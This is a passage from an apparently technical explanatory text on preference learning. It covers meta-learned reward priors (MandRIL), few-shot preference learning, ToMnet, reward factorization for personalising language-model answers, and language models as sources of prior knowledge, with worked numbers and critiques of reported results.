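EM with at most three groups did about nine times worse than learning from each demonstration alone, even though three was the right number. It ended with 2.2 groups on average, so it often merged drivers who wanted different things. The Dirichlet process did better than learning from each demonstration alone, but its gain was much smaller than EM's loss. In a second experiment, on an 8 × 8 grid, neither grouping method helped much when each person gave only a few demonstrations. Sorting people into groups takes data, and a single short demonstration may not show which group someone belongs to.

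### Learning where to start

These methods work with rewards that are weighted sums of a few features, or with very small environments. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to infer rewards directly from images, using a neural network with far too many weights to estimate from a handful of demonstrations. Their method, MandRIL, uses meta-training, or training on many earlier tasks to make it possible to learn a new one from few examples. It searches for one set of starting weights, θ, that a few small corrections can turn into a good reward function for any task of the same kind.

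Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take an earlier task and divide its demonstrations into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Starting from θ, work out how often a noisy planner with the current reward function would visit each state. Compare this with how often the training demonstrations visit it, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference. This inner update gives task-specific weights φ.
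3. Measure how improbable the held-out demonstrations are under φ. This is the outer loss.
4. Change θ so that the inner update would have led to a lower outer loss, and repeat with other tasks.

In symbols, with α as the size of the inner step and L as the negative log-probability of the demonstrations, the method solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{tasks}} L_{\text{held-out}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)$$

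The fourth step takes the most computation because calculating how θ affects the outer loss means differentiating through the inner update, which itself requires solving a planning problem. MandRIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but it still requires a model of how actions change the state.

For a new task, the learner starts at θ and makes the same kind of inner update with the few demonstrations it has. In the example with one number, if the loss is half the squared distance from the average observation x̄, one step gives θ + α(x̄ − θ). This equals the shrinkage estimate when α = n/(n + 1/τ²), which is 0.5 for ten observations and τ² = 0.1. So θ acts as the prior's mean, and the step size determines how close the estimate stays to it. Xu and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Grant and colleagues that extends this to linear models, where a few steps of gradient descent from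 θ find the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on θ. The prior's spread depends on the size and number of steps and on the curvature of the loss.

Taking more inner steps weakens the prior. With α = 0.1, one step gives the new data a weight of 10%, and 20 steps give it 88%. Xu and colleagues trained the sprite network described below with one to three inner steps, but found that its performance on new tasks kept improving with up to 20. They describe the Gaussian interpretation as only a coarse approximation for deep networks, so it is better for explaining why the method saves data than for predicting how much it saves.

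### Sprites and houses

The first test used images of a 400-cell grid with patches of grass and dirt and three small pictures (sprites) from the game StarCraft. One sprite was the goal and the other two were obstacles. Walking on grass carried twice the penalty of walking on dirt, and touching an obstacle carried eight times the penalty. After training on 1,000 such tasks, the learner got a few demonstrations of a new one. Xu and colleagues then rearranged the sprites, so a learner that had only memorised the demonstrated routes would fail, and measured how much reward a planner would lose by relying on the inferred reward function.

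MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations. A network that learned each task from scratch did much worse with so few but caught up when given 20 or more. MandRIL still did better when the new tasks used sprites that had never appeared in training, although Xu and colleagues tried only five of these. Two other meta-learners, which received the demonstrations as an extra input and had to learn how to use them, did well in the arrangement used in training but poorly in a new one.

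The second test used first-person views of simulated houses, with each pixel labeled by the kind of object it showed. In half the tasks the person went to an object or a room, and in the other half she also had to pick something up and take it elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of new tasks in which a planner succeeded using the reward inferred from five demonstrations of each task.

| Method | Pick up and carry | Navigate | All, familiar houses | All, new houses |
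|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| Ordinary pre-training, then IRL | 37.3 | 83.7 | 60.8 | 73.3 |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 76.5 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 77.3 | 82.6 |
| MandRIL before the five demonstrations | 6.0 | 35.3 | 20.7 | 25.3 |

The total of 77.3% looks too high given its two parts. The other rows imply that about half the tasks in familiar houses were navigation, and with the same mix MandRIL's total would be about 72%. In new houses it would be about 80%. MandRIL would still be ahead of learning from scratch, but by about 6 points instead of 12 in familiar houses and 3 instead of 6 in new ones. Most of the advantage comes from the carrying tasks, where the reward function is more complicated. Five demonstrations are nearly enough to learn a navigation task without any prior.

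The starting weights were of little use on their own, since MandRIL succeeded in only 20.7% of tasks before it was given any demonstrations. It had mainly learned how to adapt quickly to a new task.

Ordinary pre-training on the same 1,004 training tasks did worse than using no earlier tasks, in both the houses and the sprite world. It looked for the one reward function that fitted the training tasks best on average, then fine-tuned it on the new task. With only one number to learn and the loss above, this averaging would lead to the same starting point as MandRIL. In a neural network the two starting points can differ, because weights that fit the average task well may be hard to correct with five demonstrations.

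### Counting the earlier demonstrations

The figure of five demonstrations per new task excludes the demonstrations used to learn the prior from 1,004 earlier tasks. The appendix on the household experiment lists 1,004 training environments and five demonstrations. If that means five for each environment, learning the prior took 5,020 demonstrations, and the number of new tasks needed to break even is 5,020 divided by the number of demonstrations saved per new task.

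Xu and colleagues tested the household tasks only with five demonstrations, so nobody knows how many a learner without the prior would need to do as well. If it needed ten, the prior would save five demonstrations per task, and it would take 1,004 new tasks, as many as the prior was trained on, to save as many demonstrations as the training used. If it needed twenty, it would take about 335.

In the sprite experiment, by contrast, we know roughly how many demonstrations the prior saves on a new task, because learning from scratch caught up at about 20. We don't know how many demonstrations are needed to learn the prior. Xu and colleagues computed the best policy for each of the 1,000 training tasks from its true reward function, so they could generate as many demonstrations as they needed. This is easy in a simulation, but real people would have to provide every demonstration, and nobody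 could look up their true reward functions.

A break-even point of several hundred tasks is practical for a company with a million customers, but it rules out the method for a household robot that has to learn from one family. The break-even point also depends on the new tasks coming from the same distribution as the old ones. If they gradually drift away from it, the prior saves fewer demonstrations per task, and it may start to require extra ones before the break-even point is reached.

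### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

Meta-training also works when people compare options instead of demonstrating what they want. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) used it to teach simulated robot arms household tasks. A person watches two short clips of the robot's behaviour, usually 25 steps long, and picks the better one. The learner fits a reward network to these choices with the noisy-choice rule, and the robot practises to maximise the network's reward. As more choices come in, the learner restarts from its pre-trained weights and adapts them to all the choices so far, which worked better than continuing from the latest weights.

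Hejna and Sadigh tested their learner against PEBBLE, which learns the reward function for each task from scratch. They gave their learner one-twentieth of the comparisons in PEBBLE's largest original budget.

| Task | Comparisons with pre-training | Comparisons from scratch | Break-even number of similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a window or a door | 200 | 4,000 | 395 |
| Unlock a door or press a button | 500 | 10,000 | 158 |
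| Open a drawer | 1,000 | 20,000 | 79 |
| "Sweep into" | 2,500 | 50,000 | 32 |

On every task except pressing a button, the pre-trained learner eventually did as well as a robot trained with the true reward function. On three of the tasks, it did nearly as well with half as many comparisons. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with the smaller budget. However, Hejna and Sadigh ran PEBBLE on these tasks only at the two extremes, so their results don't show that it needs 20 times as many comparisons. PEBBLE might have managed with half its original budget too.

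The last column is based on the number of comparisons used in pre-training. Hejna and Sadigh used 10 earlier tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million comparisons. Pre-training saved an average of about 15,500 comparisons per task across all six new tasks, so it would take about 97 new tasks to break even. However, a program, rather than people, answered all 1.5 million comparisons by adding up the known rewards of each clip. Pre-training therefore depended on having ten tasks for which somebody had already written a reward function, rather than on people's time to answer comparisons.

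So few comparisons were needed that people could answer them. One expert user was given 36 to 100 comparisons per task, including any they skipped. With 64 comparisons about closing a window, the pre-trained learner succeeded and PEBBLE failed completely. The difference was less clear for closing a door, where PEBBLE made some progress with 100 comparisons, probably because a robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it. The pre-trained reward function favoured grasping the handle first, and Hejna and Sadigh cite this as a case where pre-training restricts the learner too much. This is a mild form of negative transfer, since the learner had learned from earlier tasks that robots should grasp things.

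Four users also taught a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target, giving 48 answers each. The pre-trained learner did better than PEBBLE for all four. But its performance began to decline once fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward function, because a prior increases the influence of every answer, including wrong ones.

In all these tests, users judged progress towards a goal the researchers had set. The results show how few answers it takes to communicate a known goal to a robot, which is easier than finding out what someone wants when they have never put it into words. Hejna and Sadigh also expect learning from scratch to do better on a task far outside the pre-training distribution.

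### One network that learns to model many agents

A system can also learn its whole model of other minds, including how they plan, from earlier cases. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict what simulated agents would do. One part of the network condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, the *character embedding*. Another summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode, and a third uses both to predict the agent's next action or the object it will end up taking. The network's weights are the same for every agent and act as the prior, while the embedding depends on the agent's behaviour and acts as the posterior. ToMnet has no built-in reward function or planner, so its assumptions about agents all come from training.

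In the simplest experiment, ToMnet's predictions can be checked against exact probabilities. Each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, whatever the situation. Almost every agent in one population strongly favoured a single action, while most agents in another mixed their actions. If an observer sees a new agent go left once, Bayes' rule gives a 96% probability that it goes left next time in the first population and 25% in the second. After five lefts in a row, these rise to 99% and 40%. ToMnet's predictions came close to the correct probabilities after it trained on 1,000 agents from a population.

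The network made worse predictions for agents from a population it had not trained on. After one observation, a network trained on consistent agents assigns a 96% probability to the agent repeating its action, even if the agent comes from the mixed population, where agents repeat their action only 25% of the time on average. Training on both populations together largely solved this problem, because the network learned to identify which kind of agent it was observing. A broad set of earlier tasks therefore gives some protection against negative transfer, but it also gives a weaker prior for each new agent.

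In a second experiment, the agents planned routes through small mazes to reach one of four objects, and each agent strongly preferred one of them. Most agents received a small penalty for each step, but for 20% of them the penalty was so large that they usually took the nearest object. One past episode was often enough to tell the two kinds of agent apart. If an agent had made a long detour to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange again from anywhere in a new maze. If it had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would do so again, whatever that object was. Both predictions depend on weighing a preference against the step penalty, which the woman's observer could do only because somebody had supplied a formula for it.

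Rabinowitz and colleagues then used 120 agents that had themselves learned to act by trial and error. Some were blind, some could see only nearby squares and had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The table shows the typical probability that ToMnet gave to the action an agent really took, for 120 other agents that it had never met. (It is the geometric average, calculated from the published losses.)

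| What ToMnet used | Probability of the true action |
|---|---|
| Current state only | 33% |
| Current state and episode so far | 38% |
| Current state and four past episodes | 42% |
| All of these | 48% |
| All of these, with another agent's character embedding | 18% |

With all the information, the figure for agents from the training set was 49%, so performance was almost as good on new agents of the same kinds. The last row is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five actions. Confident knowledge about the wrong individual was far more harmful here than no knowledge of the individual.

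The embeddings sometimes revealed differences that the researchers had not planned. After they limited how much information an embedding could hold, the agents with sight but no memory separated into two clusters, depending on whether they explored by following the wall on their right or on their left. But an embedding that predicts behaviour well does not necessarily separate what an agent wants from how it plans, so it does not directly solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

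ToMnet needs few observations of each new agent but an enormous number during training. For the experiments with goals, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on two million batches of 16 examples. That total of 32 million is probably the source of Jara-Ettinger's figure for deep-learning systems. The agents were programs, so the researchers could generate as many examples as they liked. With real people, the training examples have to come from existing records, such as the choices of a service's other users or what people have written about what they want.

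## Describing a new person by what others have in common

A service with many customers usually has only a few recorded choices from each of them. These are too few to learn any one customer's preferences from scratch, but the combined records can show how people tend to differ. *Reward factorization* assumes that everyone cares about the same small set of things to different degrees. The learner infers what those things are from everybody's choices, and then only has to learn how much each one matters to a new person.

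Most recent research applies this approach to answers written by language models. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the one she prefers, and the learner has to predict her later picks.

### Basis rewards and weights

The reward that person u gives to answer y to question x is

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The K functions φ are the *basis rewards*, which are the same for everyone, while the weights w are specific to each person. This is the weighted sum of features from earlier sections, except that a neural network learns the features from many people's choices, so designers don't have to list them.

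Suppose the woman asks a chatbot the way to the far café, and two basis rewards score the answers, one for brevity and one for friendliness. Answer A scores 2 for brevity and 0 for friendliness, and answer B scores 0 and 1. At β = 1, someone with a weight of 1 on brevity and 0 on friendliness picks A with probability 0.88, and someone with those weights swapped picks it with probability 0.27. If she picks A, her choice favours the first set of weights by 3.3 to 1. Because the basis rewards can score any answer to any question, her choice is also evidence about her preferences among answers that nobody has written yet.

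Fitting the model to comparisons takes four steps:

1. The network scores both answers on every basis reward, and the learner subtracts the scores of the rejected answer from those of the chosen one. Call the differences Δφ.
2. The learner multiplies each difference by the person's weight, adds up the results and converts the total z into a probability, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the noisy-choice rule with two options and β = 1.
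3. It adjusts the network and everybody's weights together to make the choices people made more probable, by minimising −Σ log σ(w · Δφ).
4. For a new person, it keeps the network fixed and fits only her K weights to her own comparisons.

The third step doesn't determine what the basis rewards mean. If brevity and friendliness were replaced with their sum and difference, and everyone's weights were adjusted to match, every prediction would stay the same. A name such as "brevity" is therefore an interpretation that researchers add afterwards.

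### Eight weights instead of a thousand

The d/(2n) rule implies that a model with eight weights needs 80 comparisons from the new person to reach a divergence of 0.05, while a model with 1,000 weights needs 10,000.

This saving depends on some weighting of the eight basis rewards matching what she wants. If none does, her divergence is roughly 8/(2n) + b, where b is the error of the best weights. More comparisons don't reduce b. For example, if she finds two answers equally good but the best weights favour one by 1 unit, the learner will keep predicting a 73% chance that she picks it instead of 50%, a divergence of 0.12 on that pair. The table assumes an average b of 0.05.

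| Comparisons from her | 8 weights, no permanent error | 8 weights, permanent error of 0.05 | 1,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Too few for the rule |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50,000 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Even with the permanent error, eight weights predict her choices better until she has made about 10,000 comparisons, which hardly anyone would.

A single reward function for everybody is a stronger alternative, because it requires no comparisons from her. If its divergence for her is D, fitting K weights freely helps only if K/(2n) + b is less than D. With 12 weights and ten comparisons, K/(2n) alone is 0.6, while giving both options equal probability results in a divergence of at most 0.69. The rule isn't accurate with so few comparisons, but it shows why a learner with ten comparisons needs a prior over the weights as well as shared basis rewards.

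### What each method shares

Two methods learn such a prior in different ways. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta Reward Modeling, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) presents Variational Reward Factorization. Both papers compare their method with earlier ones, including PAL, VPL and LoRe, and the second also tests PReF.

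| Method | What people share | What the learner infers about a new person |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | A few prototypes, or typical sets of preferences | Her mixture of prototypes, which sets the ideal point that good answers should be near |
| VPL | An encoder and a reward network | A latent variable, a hidden list of numbers that the encoder computes from her past choices |
| LoRe | Basis rewards | Weights that fit her comparisons |
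| PReF | Basis rewards | Weights that fit her comparisons, with a penalty on large ones |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Basis rewards and starting weights | A small correction to the starting weights |
| Variational Reward Factorization | Basis rewards, their positions in a preference space and an encoder | Her position in that space and how uncertain it is, which together give her weights |

LoRe is short for low-rank reward modelling. The rewards form a table with a row for each person and a column for each answer. *Low rank* means that the whole table can be reproduced from a few basis rows of rewards, combined using a different set of weights for each person. With eight basis rows, a table for 1,000 people and 10,000 answers takes 88,000 numbers instead of 10 million.

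Meta Reward Modeling uses the kind of meta-training that MandRIL applied to reward networks, but adapts only the weights on its basis rewards to each person. In training, it fits these weights to a tenth of each earlier person's comparisons and uses the other nine-tenths to improve both the starting weights and the basis rewards. People whose choices it predicts badly count for more in training, so that the starting point doesn't suit only the majority.

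In Variational Reward Factorization, the encoder turns each comparison i into an estimate μᵢ of the person's position, with variance σᵢ². The learner combines them as

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

so that more certain estimates count for more. Each basis reward also has a position and a variance, and its weight is larger the closer it is to the person. Even one comparison places her somewhere in a space learned from other people. In this formula, however, two comparisons that contradict each other reduce the uncertainty as much as two that agree. Someone with inconsistent tastes can look uncertain only if the encoder finds her comparisons uncertain one by one.

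The method also moves its predictions closer to 50% when the basis rewards disagree about a pair of answers. If two of them have equal weight, and one scores answer A 3 units above B while the other scores B 1 unit above A, then A scores 1 unit higher on average. The ordinary formula gives A a probability of 73%, while this method gives 65%. On real conversations, Lee and colleagues found that the typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 2.7 percentage points with this method, compared with 8.4 for a single reward function for everybody.

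### Results on new people

Both papers train on half of the people in a dataset and test on the other half, using a few comparisons from each new person to adapt to them. Two of the datasets record real people's judgments. In Reddit TL;DR, annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, and in PRISM, crowdworkers rated language models' answers during conversations.

The third dataset, PersonalLLM, contains only simulated people. Ten existing reward models score eight answers to each question, and each simulated person is a random weighting of those ten models. The assumption behind reward factorization therefore holds by construction. In the most varied version, nearly all of a person's weight usually falls on one model, so there are effectively about ten kinds of people.

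The table gives the percentage of new people's choices that each method predicted correctly. For TL;DR, both papers trained on 150 comparisons from each of the 20 earlier annotators.

| Data and source | New people | Comparisons from each | One reward for everybody | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, Lee and colleagues | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 90.5 | 95.1 |
| TL;DR, Lee and colleagues | 20 real | 50 | 60.4 | 62.4 |
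| PRISM, Lee and colleagues | 623 real | About 10 | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| TL;DR, Cai and colleagues | 20 real | 50 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| PRISM, Cai and colleagues | About 640 real | From about 3 conversations | 64.2 | 64.9 |

Personalisation removed about half of the errors in predicting simulated people's choices, but for real people it added one or two correct predictions per hundred choices. Simulated people always choose the answer with the higher score and their preferences fit the model exactly, so their results are a poor guide to how well personalisation can work with real people's data.

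Cai and colleagues also report slightly higher figures, 69.8% on TL;DR and 65.2% on PRISM, for a version of Meta Reward Modeling that uses a newer pretrained model to process the answers. Most of the competing methods used an older model, so part of this version's lead does not come from personalisation. The table gives the figures for the version with the older model.

The pretrained model mattered more than personalisation. On TL;DR, Lee and colleagues scored 60.4% with one reward for everybody, starting from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues scored 68.2%, also with one reward for everybody, but started from an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on a large set of other people's comparisons. The different starting models probably explain most of the gap, though the papers also split the data differently.

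Neither paper trained a completely separate model for each person. The closest test is on PRISM, where Cai and colleagues removed parts of their method. Accuracy for new people was 63.1% when they fitted each person's weights independently, without learned starting weights, and 63.8% when they adapted a whole network to each person instead of a few weights. Both did worse than treating everyone alike, which scored 64.2%. PReF also did worse than one shared reward for new people when the simulated people were most varied. It predicted 94.4% of choices by people it had trained on but 81.1% for new people with nine comparisons each, compared with 90.5% for the shared reward.

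Every method that Cai and colleagues tested did better with more comparisons from a new person, though LoRe improved noticeably only with larger numbers of them. Lee and colleagues tested their method on PRISM with one, three, five, seven or nine comparisons from each new person. It outperformed its competitors at every number of comparisons. Its lead over PAL, the next best method, was largest (1.9 points) with a single comparison, as one would expect from a good prior.

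The papers' results for the earlier methods conflict. On PRISM, PAL did slightly better than one reward for everybody in Lee and colleagues' tests (60.8% against 60.2%) but clearly worse in Cai and colleagues' (61.4% against 64.2%). Meta Reward Modeling gained nothing from more than two basis rewards, while Variational Reward Factorization did best with eight or twelve. It is therefore too early to say how many dimensions people's tastes in answers have, or which method describes them best.

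Average accuracy could hide people whom a method serves badly. Meta Reward Modeling predicted only 37.9% of choices for the worst-served tenth of new people in PRISM, below the 50% expected from guessing, but chance variation alone could produce a figure this low. Each person probably had about nine test comparisons. If everyone were equally predictable at 65%, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%, and the lower half about 53%, close to the 53.2% that Cai and colleagues report. Finding out whether some people are really harder to predict would take many more test comparisons per person.

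### When adapting does harm

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, studied *mixture-of-experts* reward models. Each expert is in effect a basis reward, and a router sets the experts' weights for each question. They trained models with 20 experts on a large pool of comparisons, then used 50 comparisons from a new person to adapt only the router.

For five simulated people from PersonalLLM, the accuracy of two conventional mixtures fell by 0.74 and 0.90 points from an initial 93.5%. Chance may explain part of these small losses, but they fit the rule above. Fitting 20 weights to 50 comparisons leaves a divergence of about 0.2, which outweighs the benefit of adapting when the unadapted model already predicts nearly all of a person's choices.

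The same two mixtures improved by 9 to 10 points on a different test, where they started at only 44%. Each "person" in this test stood for one of seven attributes, such as humour or scientific rigour, and preferred whichever answer had more of it. The mixtures had so much room to improve that adapting helped more than the extra estimation error hurt.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the experts. Ordinary training produces experts that score answers almost identically, so changing their weights has little effect. They added penalties that make the router use few experts for each question but all of them across questions, and that keep the experts' scores from being correlated. This *sparse* mixture gained 25.8 points on the attributes and ended at 72.1%. It had gained about 14 points after five comparisons, and gains began to level off at around 100 comparisons. On the simulated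 people, it gained 2.5 points but ended only 0.6 points above where the conventional mixtures had started, because it had started below them.

The sparse mixture's result on attributes is less impressive than it looks, because a simpler learner would have done about as well. That learner would use the 50 comparisons only to decide whether a person agrees or disagrees with an ordinary reward model, which has no experts. The ordinary model scored below 50% on five of the seven attributes, so it usually preferred the wrong answer on those five. Reversing its preferences there would give an average of 72.6%. On creativity and originality, the simpler learner would have reached 81%, against the sparse mixture's 60%. The mixtures couldn't reverse preferences in this way because a router's weights are never negative.

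### A ranker without the person's comparisons

Comparisons may also add little if the learner already has other information about the person. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) had a language model write 64 candidate texts for each request, with a profile of the user in its instructions. A small network, the ranker, then picked one using the language model's internal representations of the request, the profile and each candidate. They had trained the ranker on other requests to predict which candidate would overlap most in wording with the user's own text.

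The ranker was compared with personalised reward models on explanations of why a product or place would suit a particular Amazon, Yelp or Google user. The other methods received comparisons based on up to eight of the user's earlier interactions, while the ranker received none. The table shows how much the chosen text overlapped with the user's reference text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
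|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker, no comparisons from the user | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |

The ranker matched VPL, the strongest of the tested methods in this section. GPO, which uses the user's labelled examples directly instead of reducing them to a few weights, did slightly better than both.

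Ma and colleagues then gave each user the weights or examples that belonged to someone else. This changed the score of every trained method by at most 0.0008, so the methods' inferences about individuals had almost no effect on which text they chose. This is probably because the language model had already used the profile when it wrote the candidates, which left little individual variation for the weights to explain.

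This is only weak evidence against learning from real comparisons, because a program labelled the pairs by how closely each text matched the user's wording, and a user may prefer an explanation that sounds nothing like her own writing. The ranker's advantage also disappears for a user without a profile. But swapping in a stranger's weights is a useful test that the experiments on PRISM and TL;DR lack. If a learner predicts a user's choices equally well after the swap, it has learned only about people in general.

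### Earlier users as basis rewards

A learner can also describe a new person directly as a mixture of earlier people, without searching for abstract basis rewards. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) does this for app screens that a language model designs on request. Twenty real participants judged the same 600 pairs of screens, which produced 12,000 comparisons. On average, any two participants agreed on only 62% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

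A new user makes eight comparisons, which takes two to three minutes. The learner uses them to set a weight for each of the 20 earlier participants. To predict her choice between two new screens, it finds similar-looking pairs in the dataset and combines the earlier participants' choices on those pairs, using those weights.

Eight comparisons are too few to identify the earlier participant most like the new person. If a like-minded participant would agree with her on 80% of pairs and a typical one on 62%, eight randomly chosen comparisons would favor the like-minded participant over the typical one by less than 2 to 1 on average. The learner therefore has to spread the weight over several earlier participants. Peng and colleagues also choose the eight pairs to be informative.

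In their offline tests, this method predicted choices better than the alternatives at every number of comparisons they tried. They then tested it with 12 new users, who preferred the screens it selected to those from all the other approaches. One of those approaches gave the language model each user's written description of their preferences. Twelve people is a small sample, but the result suggests that a few choices can convey tastes that people find hard to put into words.

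The earlier participants each spent two and a half to four hours on their judgements, which comes to roughly $800 to $1,200 in total at the study's rate of $15.55 an hour. If each new user would otherwise have to judge all 600 pairs, the 12,000 earlier comparisons would be recouped after about 20 new users. Nobody has shown that a new user would need to judge all 600, so the break-even point could be much later.

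### People outside the shared space

None of these experiments tests how well a shared space works for people from a different population. The new people in PRISM and TL;DR were a random half of the same crowdworkers or annotators. Lee and colleagues found that the new people relied on much the same basis rewards as the earlier ones, as expected from a random split. Twenty annotators are also a very small sample of the people who might read a summary.

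Whether a method can describe an unusual person depends partly on which weights it allows. In Variational Reward Factorization, the weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so each person's reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards. If every basis reward scores friendly answers higher than unfriendly ones, no weights can describe someone who finds friendliness irritating. Meta Reward Modeling doesn't impose this limit, so it could give a negative weight to a basis reward that favors friendliness.

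Negative weights don't help if the new person cares about something that no basis reward measures. For example, someone who uses a screen reader needs buttons with text labels that the software can read aloud. Comparisons from people who judge screens by looking at them contain no information about this need, so collecting more of them would not add the missing dimension.

It is also hard to notice when the shared space describes one person badly. One check is to hold back some of her comparisons and see whether her own weights predict them better than one reward for everybody. Suppose the two models disagree on one pair in ten, and her weights raise accuracy by 2 points, about the gain for real people. It would take about 1,000 held-back comparisons for that difference to be twice its standard error. A company can measure the average benefit over many customers, but it usually can't tell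 whether a particular customer is better off.

### Preferences that change with the task

A fixed set of weights can also fail when a person's trade-offs change with the situation. The woman may want a short answer when she asks for directions and a long one when she asks about a medicine. If most people want the same, fixed weights still work, because the basis rewards depend on the question and can score brevity differently for directions and medicines. But if the change is peculiar to her, no single set of weights describes her. Separate weights for five kinds of question would require 400 comparisons by the d/(2n) rule instead of 80.

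How much to personalise also depends on the task. In Peng and colleagues' study, participants agreed on 72% of pairs of forms, but on only about 54% to 57% of pairs of camera screens, media players and login pages. A single reward for everyone can predict choices between forms fairly well, but would do little better than guessing for media players.

Some tastes carry over between tasks better than others. Thirteen of the participants explained their choices on the most divisive pairs, and the researchers scored each person's explanations on four dimensions. They then split the requests randomly into halves and compared the scores. The typical correlation between the halves was 0.92 for preferring readability to visual polish, 0.84 for preferring simple screens to complete ones, 0.68 for the use of images and 0.53 for light or dark colours. People's explanations may differ from what caused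 their choices, but the figures suggest that a learner should be slower to assume that someone who chose a dark music player also wants a dark calendar than to assume that someone who chose a simple one also wants a simple calendar.

Preferences can also change over time, but Cai and colleagues assume that a person's preferences stay the same while the learner adapts to her. They note that existing datasets mostly record each person's preferences at one point in time, so testing a method that tracks changes would require new data.

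## Using language models as a source of prior knowledge

Data from earlier customers doesn't help predict a need that none of them had, but somebody has probably written about that need. Language models learn from vast amounts of text in which people explain what they want, complain and give reasons. De Font-Reaulx's dislike of scorpions in his bedroom never shows in his behaviour, but a language model would predict it because nearly everybody shares it. A language model can therefore supply a prior for a new person even when nobody has collected comparisons from similar people. It helps least with preferences that depend on the details of one person's life.

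### Where a language model fits in Bayes' rule

A language model can supply the prior or the likelihood (the probability of the observed behaviour under each hypothesis) for Bayes' rule. It can also describe the behaviour in a form the rule can use.

A language model can supply the prior by proposing hypotheses and estimating how probable each one is. We have considered two explanations for the woman's walk to the far café: she prefers its coffee, or she has never noticed the near one. A language model might add that she has a loyalty card, that she is meeting a friend, or that the near café only takes cash. An explanation missing from the list has a prior probability of zero, and no number of walks can raise it. If the loyalty card and the friend predict the same walks, the odds between them after a hundred walks are still the odds the model assigned at the start.

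The noisy-choice rule is enough to calculate the likelihood of a walk, but no such formula covers what people say. Suppose the woman asks an assistant whether there is anywhere quieter than the near café. A language model can estimate how likely someone would be to ask this if they wanted to go to the near café, and how likely if they didn't. If its estimates are 5% and 20%, the question is 4 to 1 evidence that she doesn't want to go there.

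The third use of a language model is to turn raw records, such as photographs or web pages, into features. The model might extract which cafés were open, what they charged and which one the person chose. Any detail it omits can't serve as evidence later.

Asking the model directly what the person wants combines all of this in one request. *Value of Information* (2026) includes two such prompts for an assistant that helps people choose flights. One shows the user's earlier choices and tells the model to infer the preferences behind them and pick a flight. The other asks for the probability of each possible state of a single preference, and begins by telling the model it is "calibrating a probabilistic user model". Direct prompts are easy to write, but nobody can see which prior the answer depends on or how much each choice changed the answer, and telling a model to be calibrated doesn't ensure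 that it is.

### Behaviour as a short program

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, use a language model to propose hypotheses that are computer programs rather than preferences. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. An observer can predict what someone at a crossing will do without knowing where she is going or why.

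Their method, ROTE, works as follows:

1. A language model with 16 billion parameters reads what an agent has seen and done so far, usually 20 steps, and writes 30 short Python programs that might have produced it.
2. Each program gets a prior probability, the product of the probabilities that the language model gave to each piece of its text.
3. ROTE runs each program on the observed steps. An action that the program predicted gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally.
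4. It multiplies the prior by these probabilities, and replaces programs that predicted none of the steps.
5. The programs then vote on the next action, each weighted by its posterior probability.

With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction has a likelihood of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02. A program that predicts one more step correctly than another is therefore favored by a factor of 45, so 20 steps can separate the candidates decisively. The prior also has a strong effect, because every extra piece of text lowers a program's probability. If the pieces have a typical probability of 0.9, then 200 extra ones lower it as much as five or six wrong predictions. Jha and colleagues limit this penalty by setting a minimum probability of one in a million for each program. Strictly speaking, this is not a prior, because the language model is given the 20 steps before it writes the programs,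 so the same evidence counts in both the prior and the likelihood.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on a 10 × 10 grid with coloured blocks. Some agents followed one of ten handwritten scripts, such as patrolling the walls or carrying a green block to a corner. Ten people controlled the others, acting out their own interpretations of the scripts. In a third test, language models did chores in a household simulator, and the task was to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next. The table shows the percentage of actions predicted correctly. For the two methods compared with ROTE, it gives the best result from three language models.

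| Method | Scripted agents, next ten actions | People, next ten actions | Household agents, next tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE, basic version | 47.9 | 29.6 | 53.7 |
| Asking a language model directly | 34.0 | 17.6 | 33.3 |
| AutoToM | 20.2 | 15.6 | 5.0 |
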